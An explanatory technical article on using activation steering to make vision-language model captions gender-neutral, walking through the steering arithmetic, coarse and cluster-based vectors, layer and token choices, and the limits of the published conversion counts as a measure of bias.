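# Activation steering to replace gendered words with neutral ones in image captions: methods, measurement and side effects

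## What is activation steering, and what counts as gender bias in an image caption?

Activation steering changes the output of a trained neural network by editing the numbers it computes while processing an input, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it mostly on language models, for instance to make a passage more cheerful or a chatbot more likely to refuse harmful requests. It also works on vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. Given a photograph of somebody on a dirt bike, such a model may well write "a man riding a dirt bike". In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) steered a model to write "a person" instead, and they present this as gender debiasing. Judging that description requires knowing what steering edits and what "gender bias" means for a one-sentence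 caption, where the term covers at least three different faults.

### How a vision-language model writes a caption

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). The connector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into a form the language model can process. The language model then generates the text. In LLaVA, which Khayatan and colleagues used for most of their results, the encoder is CLIP (a network trained to match images with text), the connector has two layers, and the language model is Vicuna-1.5, with seven billion parameters.

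Text enters the language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, so a sentence also becomes a row of vectors. The image's vectors join the same row, which then holds vectors for the photograph, the instruction (something like "describe this image") and the caption generated so far.

This row passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions in the row. The vector that represents one token at one layer is called an activation. By the later layers, the activation at the word "a" contains information about the photograph and the likely next word, as well as the meaning of "a".

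At the top of the stack the model rescales the last activation in the row and turns the result, $h$, into word scores. Every token $w$ in the vocabulary has its own output vector $u_w$, and the score of $w$ is the dot product $u_w \cdot h$ (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). A function with the name softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_{w'} e^{u_{w'} \cdot h}}$$

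Suppose the caption so far is "a", and the model gives "man" a probability of 55 percent and "person" 25 percent. Under the simplest rule, the model picks the most likely token, "man", adds it to the end of the row and repeats the procedure until it produces a token that marks the end. By the formula, the ratio between the two probabilities depends only on $(u_{\text{man}} - u_{\text{person}}) \cdot h$, which is about 0.8 in this example. If steering changes $h$ enough to make this number negative, "person" becomes more likely than "man". The rest of the caption then continues from "a person", so the later words may also differ.

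The odds come from training data. For captions, researchers rely heavily on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs from Flickr, most with five captions written independently by paid online workers. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) lists the workers' instructions, which included describing all the important parts of the scene, using at least eight words and not giving anyone a proper name. None of the instructions were about gender. Some workers evidently guessed it, because *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) points to photographs where a person's gender is unclear but the human caption names the gender that is more likely in that setting.

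Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) introduced CIDEr, a common quality score for captions. It measures how much a caption overlaps with human captions of the same image in sequences of one to four words, giving less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset. If people wrote "man", a caption with "person" loses some overlap, even where "person" is the better word.

### How steering works

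Steering intervenes in the middle of this process. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run the model on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer each time, and subtract the second set from the first. The difference is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model continues an unrelated text makes the continuation more affectionate.

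One pair of words is a thin basis for a direction, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in other ways too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. Write $\bar{a}_{+}$ for the average activation over examples with a property and $\bar{a}_{-}$ for the average over examples without it. Then

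$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $h$ is now an activation at the chosen layer while the model runs, $h'$ is its edited version, and α is the steering strength. A positive strength pushes toward the property and a negative one pushes away from it. At zero the original model comes back.

Steering too strongly spoils the text, so users have to look for a range of strengths that has an effect and still leaves the prose intact. They also have to choose the layer, usually by trying several, and which token positions to edit. Turner and colleagues edit only some positions, while Panickssery and colleagues edit every token after the user's prompt. But producing a vector takes little compute, because the model only has to run on the examples, with no training step. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single graphics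 processor to produce one.

A variant deletes a direction where the basic method adds one. Let $f$ be a vector of length one along the direction in question. The part of $h$ that lies along it is $(h \cdot f)f$, and projection removal subtracts exactly that part:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot f)f$$

Addition with a fixed strength shifts every activation by the same amount. Removal shifts each activation according to how much of the direction it already contains, so an activation with almost none of it barely changes.

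In a vision-language model, the edit normally happens inside the language model, after the connector. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this for its own method and for earlier ones. Steering therefore leaves the image input unaltered and changes how the language model processes it. To make captions neutral, researchers collect activations from captions with a gendered term ("man", "girl") and from captions with a neutral term ("person", "child"). The steering vector points from the gendered group to the neutral group. Khayatan and colleagues use one vector for all images in a coarse version of this method and several vectors in a fine-grained version.

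### The assumption that concepts are directions

This arithmetic helps only if a concept such as gender corresponds, at least roughly, to a straight direction among the activations. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the best-known example, which uses single words. The vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so roughly the same step leads from the female word to the male word in both pairs.

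*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version, in which an activation is a plain sum with one vector for each concept present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

If that is right, one can see why subtracting averages should work, and also how it can go wrong. Whatever the gendered and the neutral captions have in common, on average, cancels. What remains is

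$$v = (c_{\text{neutral}} - c_{\text{gendered}}) + (\bar{r}_{\text{neutral}} - \bar{r}_{\text{gendered}})$$

where $\bar{r}$ stands for the average of everything else in each group. Matched pairs, like those of Panickssery and colleagues, keep the second bracket small. Captions of different photographs give no such guarantee. If the gendered group happens to contain more close-ups and the neutral group more distant figures, the vector will carry some "distant figure" along with "person".

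Concepts can also overlap inside the model, however carefully one picks the examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) cites a case from word vectors in which "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". Gender and occupation overlap in those vectors, so changing one also changes the other. This is a concern for captions because the occupation is often worth reporting.

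People disagree about how far the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Braun separates a weak version, in which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them do, and considers the strong version almost certainly false for today's type of language model. In some experimental networks, for example, the inner and outer parts of the same axis represent different categories, whereas the hypothesis would predict that they represent smaller and larger amounts of one category.

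The weak version has much better support. Simple linear classifiers can read sentiment, truthfulness or gender from the activations, and for several of these features, editing the activations along linear directions has changed the output. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also describes a theoretical argument that next-token prediction and the usual training algorithm together push a network toward linear representations. Steering only requires the weak version to hold for the concept being steered. Khayatan and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method and acknowledge that not every feature is linear.

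### Three faults under one name

If a vector does push captions toward "person", whether that reduces bias depends on which kind of bias is meant. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier research on caption fairness for using an "underspecified" notion of bias, and the criticism is fair for gender. The example captions below are invented.

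A model sees a photograph of someone in a heavy coat and hood, facing away from the camera, and writes "a man walking a dog in the snow". This is unneeded gender, because the caption names a gender that the photograph doesn't show and the description doesn't require. People disagree about which images the problem applies to. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits it to images that leave gender unclear. Where gender is evident, it keeps the gendered word and counts its loss as damage. But the harms listed by Wang and colleagues include imposing identity categories on people without their consent, and that objection also applies to a clear portrait. The two views can therefore disagree about whether replacing "woman" with "person" improves a caption or damages it.

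Suppose a photo shows a woman in overalls bent over an open car hood, her face in plain view, and a model captions it "a man repairing a car". The model has named the wrong gender because of the surroundings. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *Women also Snowboard*, where captioners infer gender from a kitchen, a laptop or a snowboard. They add that a model can also get the gender right from such cues, in which case it is "right for the wrong reasons".

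The remaining kind of bias is in the words that don't state the person's gender. Two photographs show a speaker in a suit at a lectern and differ only in the speaker's gender. One caption reads "a man in a suit giving a speech" and the other "a smiling woman in a suit standing at a lectern". Both captions are accurate, including about gender, but the first describes what the man is doing while the second focuses on how the woman looks. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) calls this gender → context bias, because the person's gender affects the rest of the description, and calls the mechanic's case context → gender bias.

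Replacing gendered terms with neutral ones directly addresses only unneeded mentions of gender. The mechanic's caption becomes "a person repairing a car", which is no longer false, but only because it omits gender, so the model is no better at telling women from men. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) measures the two problems separately. Its reveal rate is the share of captions that mention gender at all, and its error rate is the share that mention the wrong gender or, for a single person, both. A caption without gendered terms counts as correct, so a model that always wrote "person" would have an error rate of zero.

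A model can also have one of these faults without another. If it mentions everyone's gender and always gets it right, its captions contain many unneeded gendered words but no wrong ones. Hirota and colleagues warn that efforts to make a model get gender right can make its other words more stereotyped. In the example of the two speakers, the captions still differ after the gendered words are replaced: one reads "a smiling person in a suit standing at a lectern" and the other "a person in a suit giving a speech". Steering might reduce that difference indirectly, because the model writes the later words after "person" instead of "woman", but replacing the gendered word doesn't ensure this.

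## How does steering change "a man" into "a person"?

Khayatan and colleagues build the neutral vector from captions that the model has already written for COCO photographs. They sort the photographs using two lists of eight words each. The gendered list has "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "gentleman", "lady", "male" and "female". The neutral list has "person", "individual", "child", "kid", "children", "youth", "adult" and "human". A photograph joins the gendered group if the human caption and the model's own caption both contain a gendered term, and the neutral group if both contain a neutral term. For the three models they tested, they list 420 gendered and 198 neutral examples for LLaVA, 446 and 227 for Idefics2, and 534 and 285 for Qwen2-VL-Instruct. Each example contributes an activation from one chosen layer, and the rest of the method is mostly arithmetic on these two groups of activations.

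The sorting rule makes it likely that the two groups also differ in what the photographs show, and the vector would then include that difference. A COCO worker and the model probably agree on a word like "person" or "child" more often for children and for small or wrapped-up figures. Age is the clearest difference, since four of the eight neutral words refer to young people and only two of the gendered words do. Taken literally, the rule also allows "a man holding a child" in both groups.

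### Coarse steering: one vector for every image

Call the gendered activations $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and the neutral ones $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all from the same layer $l$. The coarse vector $s_c$ is the neutral average minus the gendered average:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i$$

Steering then follows the usual formula, $h' = h + \alpha\, s_c$, and the next layer receives $h'$ in place of $h$. The gender test sets the steering strength α to 1, so an activation at the gendered average would move exactly to the neutral average.

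An activation in LLaVA's language model has 4,096 numbers. A simplified example has only two, and it skips the layers that normally come after the edit, so the model turns the edited activation directly into word scores. The first number measures how strongly the model leans toward a gendered word. The second measures how prominent a human figure is in the picture, and a higher value makes both "man" and "person" a little more likely.

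The gendered examples have an average activation of (1.8, 0.9) and the neutral ones (−1.2, 0.7). Subtracting the gendered average from the neutral one gives the steering vector (−3, −0.2). The output vector of "man" is (1, 0.2) and that of "person" is (−1, 0.2). Suppose the model is captioning a new photograph, the caption so far is "a", and the activation at that position is (2, 1). Without steering, "man" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2, and "person" scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.2 = −1.8. Steering changes these scores as follows.

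| Steering strength α | Edited activation | Score of "man" | Score of "person" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | −1.8 | man |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.68 | −0.32 | man |
| 1 | (−1, 0.8) | −0.84 | 1.16 | person |

The gap between the two scores is 4 − 6α, so "person" scores higher than "man" once α passes two thirds. If these were the only words in the vocabulary, the probability of "man" would be 98 percent without steering, 73 percent at half strength and 12 percent at full strength. Half strength therefore makes "man" less likely but leaves the caption unchanged, at least if the model always picks the most likely word.

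The same steering vector can be too weak for one photograph and unnecessary for another. If the model leans more heavily toward "man" and the activation is (3.5, 1), the gap starts at 7 and steering at full strength only reduces it to 1, so the caption still contains "man". A photograph already at the neutral average gets the same push and ends up at (−4.2, 0.5), well away from the neutral examples. The vector also has the unintended effect of lowering the second number by 0.2, because the human figures in this example's neutral photographs are slightly less prominent.

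### Fine-grained steering: one vector for each cluster

Gendered captions describe varied people and scenes, such as men on surfboards, girls with cake and women at office desks. The change in activations that turns "man" into "person" may differ from the one that turns "girl" into "child", so fine-grained steering first divides the examples into clusters.

Khayatan and colleagues use k-means, a standard clustering procedure. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They set $k$ to 5, which seems to mean five clusters for the gendered activations and five for the neutral ones.

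Write $g_i$ for the centre of gendered cluster $i$ and $n_j$ for the centre of neutral cluster $j$. For each gendered centre, the method looks for the neutral centre with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction regardless of their length:

$$\cos(g_i, n_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot n_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert n_j \rVert}, \qquad m(i) = \arg\max_{j}\, \cos(g_i, n_j)$$

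Here $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is the length of $g_i$, and $m(i)$ is the number of the neutral cluster that wins. The steering vector for gendered cluster $i$ is the difference between the two centres:

$$s_i = n_{m(i)} - g_i$$

An example with age shows the possible benefit. The first number in the two-dimensional example keeps its meaning, but the second is now positive for adults and negative for children. Gendered adults sit at (2, 3), gendered children at (2, −3), neutral adults at (−1, 3) and neutral children at (−1, −3). If three quarters of the gendered examples show adults and three quarters of the neutral examples show children, the averages are (2, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). The coarse vector is then (−3, −3), so half of the change it makes is in age. It moves a gendered adult from (2, 3) to (−1, 0), midway between neutral adults and neutral children. It moves a gendered child from (2, −3)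 to (−1, −6), far past the neutral children.

Clustering avoids this problem. The gendered adults have a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the neutral adults and −0.96 with the neutral children, so the method pairs adults with adults. The resulting vector, (−3, 0), changes gender but not age. These numbers are invented, and the real imbalance may be smaller, but the two word lists make some imbalance of this kind likely.

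The real clusters may not divide so neatly, because k-means separates activations by whatever varies most among them, and that may well be the scene. Elsewhere in their article, Khayatan and colleagues cluster activations for the word "person" and interpret each centre by treating it as a final activation and listing the highest-scoring words. One cluster's list includes "mountain", "winter" and "ski", and another's includes "player" and "tennis". If the gender clusters are similar, the method would match men on ski slopes with neutral figures on ski slopes. That would also be useful, since the snow would then cancel out of the vector. But they publish no word lists for the gender clusters, so readers can't check what the five vectors represent.

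Each gendered centre takes its best match, so several gendered clusters may share a neutral partner, and a neutral cluster may go unused. Khayatan and colleagues force a one-to-one pairing for one of their comparisons between a model before and after fine-tuning, but the gender formula has no such constraint. It also sets no minimum similarity, so a gendered cluster with no good counterpart still gets a vector to the neutral cluster closest to it in angle.

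They describe another way of choosing vectors, which they use to look for useful directions in question answering. They apply each candidate vector between clusters and count which answers become more frequent. The best candidates strongly favour a small set of answers. Some led to a single answer, such as "no" or "red", and others to a pair, such as "yellow" and "orange". Five gendered and five neutral clusters would give only 25 candidates, so the same search would be feasible for gender. Cosine matching takes less compute, but it selects a vector because the clusters it joins are close in angle, without testing whether the vector makes the model write "person".

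### Layer

Khayatan and colleagues compared layers on a validation set and found that the best one depended on the task. The last layer of LLaVA worked best for short answers to questions about images from the VQAv2 dataset, while layer 20 of 32 worked best for COCO captions.

They offer no reason for the difference, but the score formula suggests one. At the last layer, apart from a final rescaling, steering changes the score of a word $w$ from $u_w \cdot h$ to

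$$u_w \cdot h + \alpha\,(u_w \cdot s_c)$$

where $u_w$ is the word's output vector and $h$ the unedited activation. The added term doesn't depend on the image or on the caption so far. Steering at the last layer is therefore close to giving each word a fixed bonus or penalty at every step. For a one-word answer that may be all one needs. In a caption of ten or fifteen words, a fixed bonus for "person" applies just as much where a verb or a colour should come next. An edit at layer 20 still has twelve layers ahead of it, and these can combine it with the rest of the sentence.

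The question-answering results are consistent with this. When Khayatan and colleagues steered LLaVA from "white" to "black" at the last layer, the number of "white" answers fell by 98, while "black" rose by 441. Most of the new "black" answers presumably replaced some other colour, so the vector did more to raise "black" in general than to turn "white" into "black". Steering from "yes" to "no" lowered "yes" and raised "no" by the same number, 828, but such questions hardly allow a third answer.

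Their plots give a second reason to prefer later layers. They projected activations for "yes" and "no", "1" and "3", and "white" and "black" onto two dimensions, and the groups separate more cleanly in deeper layers. None of the plots shows gendered and neutral captions. Even when a line can divide two groups, adding the difference between their averages to a member of one may not turn it into a plausible member of the other.

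Work on related problems suggests steering at earlier layers. Ratzlaff (2025), who used a different steering method to reduce mentions of gender, found that a layer near the middle of the language model worked best, in a small search with five validation examples for each of two datasets. In *Learning to Steer*, a follow-up from the same group, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-1.5 at layer 15 to make its answers safer and at layer 14 to reduce hallucination (statements that the image doesn't support). A layer that works for one behaviour may therefore not work for another, and Khayatan and colleagues don't state which layer they used for gender. Layer 20 is the obvious guess for LLaVA, since the gender test also uses COCO captions, but they found that layer by steering captions toward colours, places and sentiments. For Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL-Instruct, they report layers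 25 and 23 for question answering and none for captions.

### Tokens

By default, Khayatan and colleagues steer the activations at every position in the sequence, including the image and the instruction. In LLaVA-1.5 the image takes up 576 positions and the caption only about a dozen, so most of the edited activations belong to the image.

They tested which tokens to steer on questions whose answer they wanted to change from "white" to "black". Steering all tokens had the largest effect, followed by steering only the text tokens. Steering only the generated tokens had little effect, but also steering the last token of the prompt restored much of it.

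That last result follows from how the model writes, because the activation at one position determines the word at the next. The first word of an answer therefore comes from the last token of the prompt, so if the answer is the single word "white", steering the generated tokens can't change it. But in the caption "a man riding a dirt bike", the word "man" comes from the activation at "a", a token the model has generated itself. Steering only the generated tokens should therefore be able to change "man", unless the caption begins with that word. We can infer little about captions from that result, and no comparison of which tokens to steer exists for gender.

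The effect of steering image tokens depends on the layer. An edit to an image token can influence the caption only if a later layer mixes it into the positions where the model generates text, so steering image tokens after the last layer changes nothing. Steering them at layer 20 can change a lot, because the remaining layers process shifted activations for the whole image. If the gender experiment used layer 20 and the default tokens, coarse steering altered the model's representation of the photograph as well as its choice of words.

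Other methods steer a narrower set of token positions. The LessWrong post *text steers vision* describes experiments on vision-language models in which the steering vectors come only from text and the output token is never steered.

### Number of examples

Steering needs little data. Khayatan and colleagues computed steering vectors from "yes" to "no" and from "1" to "3" using different numbers of examples. Fifty examples were enough for a clear effect, and increasing the number beyond about 500 made little difference.

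The gender groups fall between these two figures. LLaVA's 420 gendered examples should give a fairly stable average, and its 198 neutral examples should give a rougher one. But fine-grained steering splits each group into clusters. With five clusters per group, the average gendered cluster would have 84 examples and the average neutral cluster about 40. Some could be much smaller, because k-means doesn't make clusters equal in size. Nobody has tested whether the centre of a cluster of fifteen or twenty captions still makes a good target.

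More data would reduce only random error. If neutral captions tend to come with more distant figures, 10,000 examples will reproduce that tendency more faithfully than 200. The remedy is to pair the same sentence with "man" and with "person", as in the matched prompts that Panickssery and colleagues used for language models. The pairs could even omit the photographs, since *text steers vision* reports that vectors derived from text alone improved visual understanding in models such as PaliGemma. Khayatan and colleagues didn't try this for gender, and it might fail because a direction derived from text alone may not match the one the model uses when processing an image.

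The steering strength of 1 was the default, and on other caption tasks quality fell sharply above it. The paper describes the position of the extracted activation only in general terms, as one activation per image, usually tied to a word of interest in the generated caption. For a gendered caption, that would presumably be the point where the model produces "man" or "girl". The position matters because the activation when the model is about to produce "man" contains different information from the activation when it has just read "man", and only the former is a natural source for a vector meant to change the word.

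Khayatan and colleagues suggest trying more sophisticated similarity measures and matching algorithms because not every feature is linear. Their suggestion concerns fine-tuned models, but it applies equally to the gender clusters, which also depend on a similarity measure and a matching rule. Clustering already makes the method a little less dependent on linearity, because five short steps can follow a curved path between two groups and a single step can't.

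### Which vector, and when

In the published test, fine-grained steering made 632 gendered terms in LLaVA's captions neutral, compared with 232 for coarse steering. The clusters may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods differ in when they steer as well as in which direction. According to the appendix, Khayatan and colleagues choose the fine-grained vector during captioning according to "the category of the token being generated", so that only gendered concepts change. By default, they add the coarse vector to every token.

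The coarse and fine-grained vectors probably also differ in the size of their push, because the difference between two cluster centres can be longer or shorter than the difference between two overall averages. In the example with adults and children, the coarse vector has a length of 4.2 and the fine-grained vectors have a length of 3, so the same strength of 1 gives pushes of different sizes.

To turn "man" into "person", the program has to edit the activation at "a", before the model generates the next word. The article doesn't explain how the program determines at that point that a gendered word is coming, or which of the five vectors fits. The project page of Khayatan and colleagues repeats the formulas for both kinds of vector but doesn't explain this either. At least four procedures would fit the description, so anyone who wants to reproduce the test will have to look for the rule in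 the published code.

- The program could caption the image twice. The first pass shows where "man" appears, and the second pass adds the vector just before that point.
- It could work one word at a time: let the model compute its next word, check the word against the gendered list, and if it is there, repeat the step with steering.
- It could compare the current activation with the gendered centres and add the vector of the closest one. This needs no knowledge of the word, but it needs a threshold, or the activation that leads to "bicycle" would also get a gender vector.
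- It could rely on labels from the test set, where the researchers already know which captions contain a gendered term.

These methods would differ a lot in practice. The first two run a word detector alongside the model, and a program that can detect that "man" is about to appear could also just block it. If the method used labels from the test set, we would learn little about how it handles new photographs, which have no labels. Comparing activations would be the most faithful to the idea of steering by concept, but also the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on how well five centres can be used to distinguish an upcoming gendered word from everything else in a caption.

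The difference in timing could favour either method. In the colour test, steering fewer tokens weakened the effect. If the same is true of captions, fine-grained steering did better despite its timing, and the case for its directions is stronger than the raw numbers suggest. But the timing may instead have helped. Steering exactly the positions where a gendered word is due leaves the image and the rest of the sentence alone, so the later layers get a cleaner signal. Both accounts are plausible, and the published comparison can't separate them.

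To do that, one would need the two combinations that are missing: the coarse vector added only where a gendered word is due, and the matched vectors added everywhere. For the second, the program would have to pick one of the five vectors for each image in advance. Parekh and colleagues show how one can make such a choice before the model has written a word. For each training example they run the model twice on the same image and question, once with an added text that shows the desired behaviour and once with a text that shows the opposite. The difference between the activations at the last token is a steering vector $z_X$ for that particular input $X$. A small network $g$ then learns to predict $z_X$ from $c_X$, the activation at the last token of the ordinary input:

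$$\text{minimise the average of } \lVert z_X - g(c_X) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{then steer with } h' = h + \alpha\, g(c_X)$$

The network has two layers with a hidden size of 100, so training it takes very little compute. For a new image, it produces a vector before the answer begins, and the program adds that vector at every generated token, regardless of what kind of word comes next.

Their experiments also come closer to a fair test of direction. They mainly compare the predicted vectors with the average of all the training vectors, applied to every input. A further control adds a random vector of the same length as the input's own vector, to measure the effect of any push of that size. The predicted vectors made answers safer and reduced hallucination more than the average vector did. This supports the general idea that a vector fitted to the input works better than an average, but it is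 weaker support for the five gender clusters. A safe answer to a request for illegal instructions (refuse) differs from a safe answer to a medical question (recommend a doctor), so averaging the two blurs them badly. The changes from "man" to "person" and from "woman" to "person" may have much more in common.

The tools for testing the other missing combination also exist. Parekh and colleagues describe an earlier method for language models, CAST, which keeps a single fixed direction and scales it by how similar the input is to a "condition vector". A similar gate, applied at each word, could hold back the coarse vector until a gendered word is close. If the vectors were scaled to equal length, running this on the same COCO images would show how many of the 400 extra conversions in LLaVA come from the clusters and how many from the timing.

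## What does a count of converted words show?

The gap of 400 conversions in LLaVA is the largest that Khayatan and colleagues report. They published one conversion count per model and method. Each percentage below is a conversion count divided by the model's total number of gendered terms.

| Model | Gendered terms | Converted by coarse steering | Converted by fine-grained steering |
|---|---|---|---|
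| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 (29%) | 632 (80%) |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 (29%) | 315 (39%) |
| Qwen2-VL-Instruct | 926 | 134 (14%) | 300 (32%) |

Fine-grained steering did better in every model, but the gain was 50 percentage points in LLaVA, 18 in Qwen2-VL-Instruct and 10 in Idefics2. LLaVA accounts for just over half of all the fine-grained conversions in the table. Anyone who looks only at LLaVA's 80 percent conversion rate will expect too much of the method, because more than 60 percent of the gendered terms remained in each of the other two models.

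Chance in the choice of photographs probably doesn't explain the differences between the models. With about 800 terms, a share near 30 percent has a margin of error of roughly three points. But each figure comes from one layer, one division into clusters and one strength, and k-means can produce different clusters from different starting centres. Khayatan and colleagues did most of their other experiments on LLaVA, so their settings may suit it best.

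### What goes into the count

The conversion count covers only the words on the two eight-word lists. Neither list has a pronoun, and the only plural is "children", so "men", "women", "boys", "girls" and "people" are missing. "Guy", "father" and "wife" are missing too. If steering changes "two men playing frisbee" to "two people playing frisbee", the count stays the same. The program also has to compare whole words, or it will find "man" inside "woman", "human" and "many".

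It isn't clear whether the count is of terms or captions. The heading of the results table refers to occurrences of gendered terms, while the main text refers to converting gendered captions. The caption "A man and a woman on a couch" has two gendered terms, so a method that changes only "man" converts half of the terms but leaves the caption gendered.

It is also unclear how many captions the totals cover. They more likely come from separate test captions than from the gendered samples counted in the appendix, which were probably used to compute the steering vectors. The totals are 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the sample counts (for LLaVA, 794 terms against 420 samples). If both described the same captions, the average caption would contain nearly two listed gendered terms, which is implausible for one short sentence. Khayatan and colleagues name the COCO test set but don't give the number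 of captions. They used 3,000 random images in their other caption experiments. If they did the same here, LLaVA wrote about 26 listed gendered terms per 100 captions and Qwen2-VL-Instruct about 31.

A more serious uncertainty is whether the sampling rule applies to the test captions. The rule requires the human caption and the model's caption to both contain a word from the same list. Khayatan and colleagues state it for the whole gender dataset, so it may cover the test captions too. If so, the test could leave out photographs where the human wrote "person" and the model wrote "man". Those are arguably the best examples of unneeded gender, because someone who saw the photograph described it without mentioning gender.

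Such photographs may well be common. The appendix lists 954 samples with a neutral word in the human caption, and LLaVA used a neutral word from the list in 198 of them, or 21 percent. It used a gendered word in 420 of the 685 samples with a gendered word in the human caption, or 61 percent. Where LLaVA didn't use a listed neutral word for a neutral sample, some of its captions probably say "people" or "skier", or mention nobody, but others presumably say "man" or "woman".

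### Right words, wrong words and stereotypes

Each conversion adds one to the count, even if the original word was correct. If LLaVA calls a mechanic "a man" and steering changes that to "a person", the count rises by one whether the mechanic is female or male.

Probably only a small minority of the gendered words in captions are wrong. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested an older captioning model, FIBER, on COCO photographs whose human captions mention only men or only women. FIBER named the wrong gender in 1.4 percent of these photographs. At that rate, about 11 of LLaVA's 794 gendered terms would be wrong, and a method that missed all of those could still convert 98 percent of the total. The count therefore mostly measures how many accurate gendered words the method removed, which not everyone would consider an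 improvement.

The count also doesn't test for stereotypes, because it combines male and female terms. COCO photographs show more men than women. A single-person COCO set that Xiang and colleagues left in its natural proportions has 538 men and 267 women. If LLaVA's 794 terms divide in about the same way, 530 are male and 264 are female. Fine-grained steering could then have reached 632 by converting every male term and only 102 female ones, or every female term and 368 male ones. In the first case, the captions would call every man "a person" but still call most women "a woman", which would suggest that only a woman's gender is worth mentioning. The published figure is consistent with either outcome, as well as with an even split.

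### Hard cases

Khayatan and colleagues don't explain how they decide that a gendered term has become a neutral one. A program could count the gendered terms that disappear. It could also require a new neutral term from the list for each one lost. Or it could count captions that had a gendered term before steering and have a neutral term and no gendered one afterwards. The next table applies these rules to short captions. The changes from "man" to "person" on a dirt bike and from "man" to "skier" come from the article, with the wording shortened, and the other cases are invented.

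| Before steering | After steering | Gendered terms lost | Terms replaced by a listed neutral term | Captions made neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a dirt bike | a person riding a dirt bike | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a man skiing down a hill | a skier skiing down a hill | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a man and his son | a person and his son | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a man riding a dirt bike | a dirt bike on a beach | 1 | 0 | 0 |
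| a man and a woman on a couch | two people on a couch | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a man and a woman on a couch | a man and a person on a couch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a man holding a child | a father holding a child | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Khayatan and colleagues present "skier" as evidence that steering finds a neutral word that suits the scene, whereas a fixed substitution would always produce "person". In another of their examples, fine-grained steering changes the caption's description of a woman lying on the floor with a racket to "a tennis player". Neither term is on their neutral list, so a rule that counts only listed neutral terms would miss both conversions.

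The count can also overstate success. "A person and his son" counts as a full success, although "his" still reveals the person's gender. A caption that no longer mentions the rider also counts as a success if the program only checks that gendered terms are absent. The caption in the last row is as gendered as before, but it counts as neutral because "father" isn't on the gendered list and "child" is on the neutral one.

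Some of these errors raise the count and others lower it, and the published totals don't show which effect is larger. The errors may also distort the comparison between methods. If fine-grained steering produces more words like "tennis player" than coarse steering does, a strict rule would understate the advantage of fine-grained steering.

None of the rules counts the reverse change, from "a person" to "a man", or checks whether the caption is still readable, so a caption that only repeated "person" ten times would count as converted. When Khayatan and colleagues steered captions toward colours, places or sentiments at strengths well above 1, the model sometimes only repeated one or two words. Their published examples at strength 1 are fluent, but they report no quality score for the gender test.

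### Other ways to count

Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, try to reduce mentions of gender, race, age and body type in longer descriptions. One of their two ways of counting those mentions is to search for word pairs that begin with a listed word, such as "black". They label the most frequent pairs by hand, so that "black man" counts as a mention of race but "black shirt" doesn't. The same check could separate "male skier" from "male dog" in a count of gender mentions.

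The other is to have a language model count the mentions. They give GPT-4o two worked examples and ask for the number of mentions in a text and the exact words. This can catch phrases that nobody put on a list. When they inspected the words GPT-4o had marked, they found its choices broad but justified. They also report that its totals nearly always match the number of words it lists, but this only checks consistency and can't reveal mentions it overlooked.

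The word-pair count and GPT-4o's count can give opposite results on whether an intervention worked. Unsteered Llama-3.2, describing COCO photographs, mentioned gender 607 times per 1,000 texts by the word-pair count and 3,396 times by GPT-4o's. After projection removal, the word-pair count fell 46 percent to 329, but GPT-4o's count rose to 3,589. For LLaVA on a set of synthetic images, the opposite happened. The word-pair count rose from 358 to 483, while GPT-4o's count fell from 1,103 to 842. Ratzlaff and colleagues nevertheless write that both measures confirm the reduction across their datasets.

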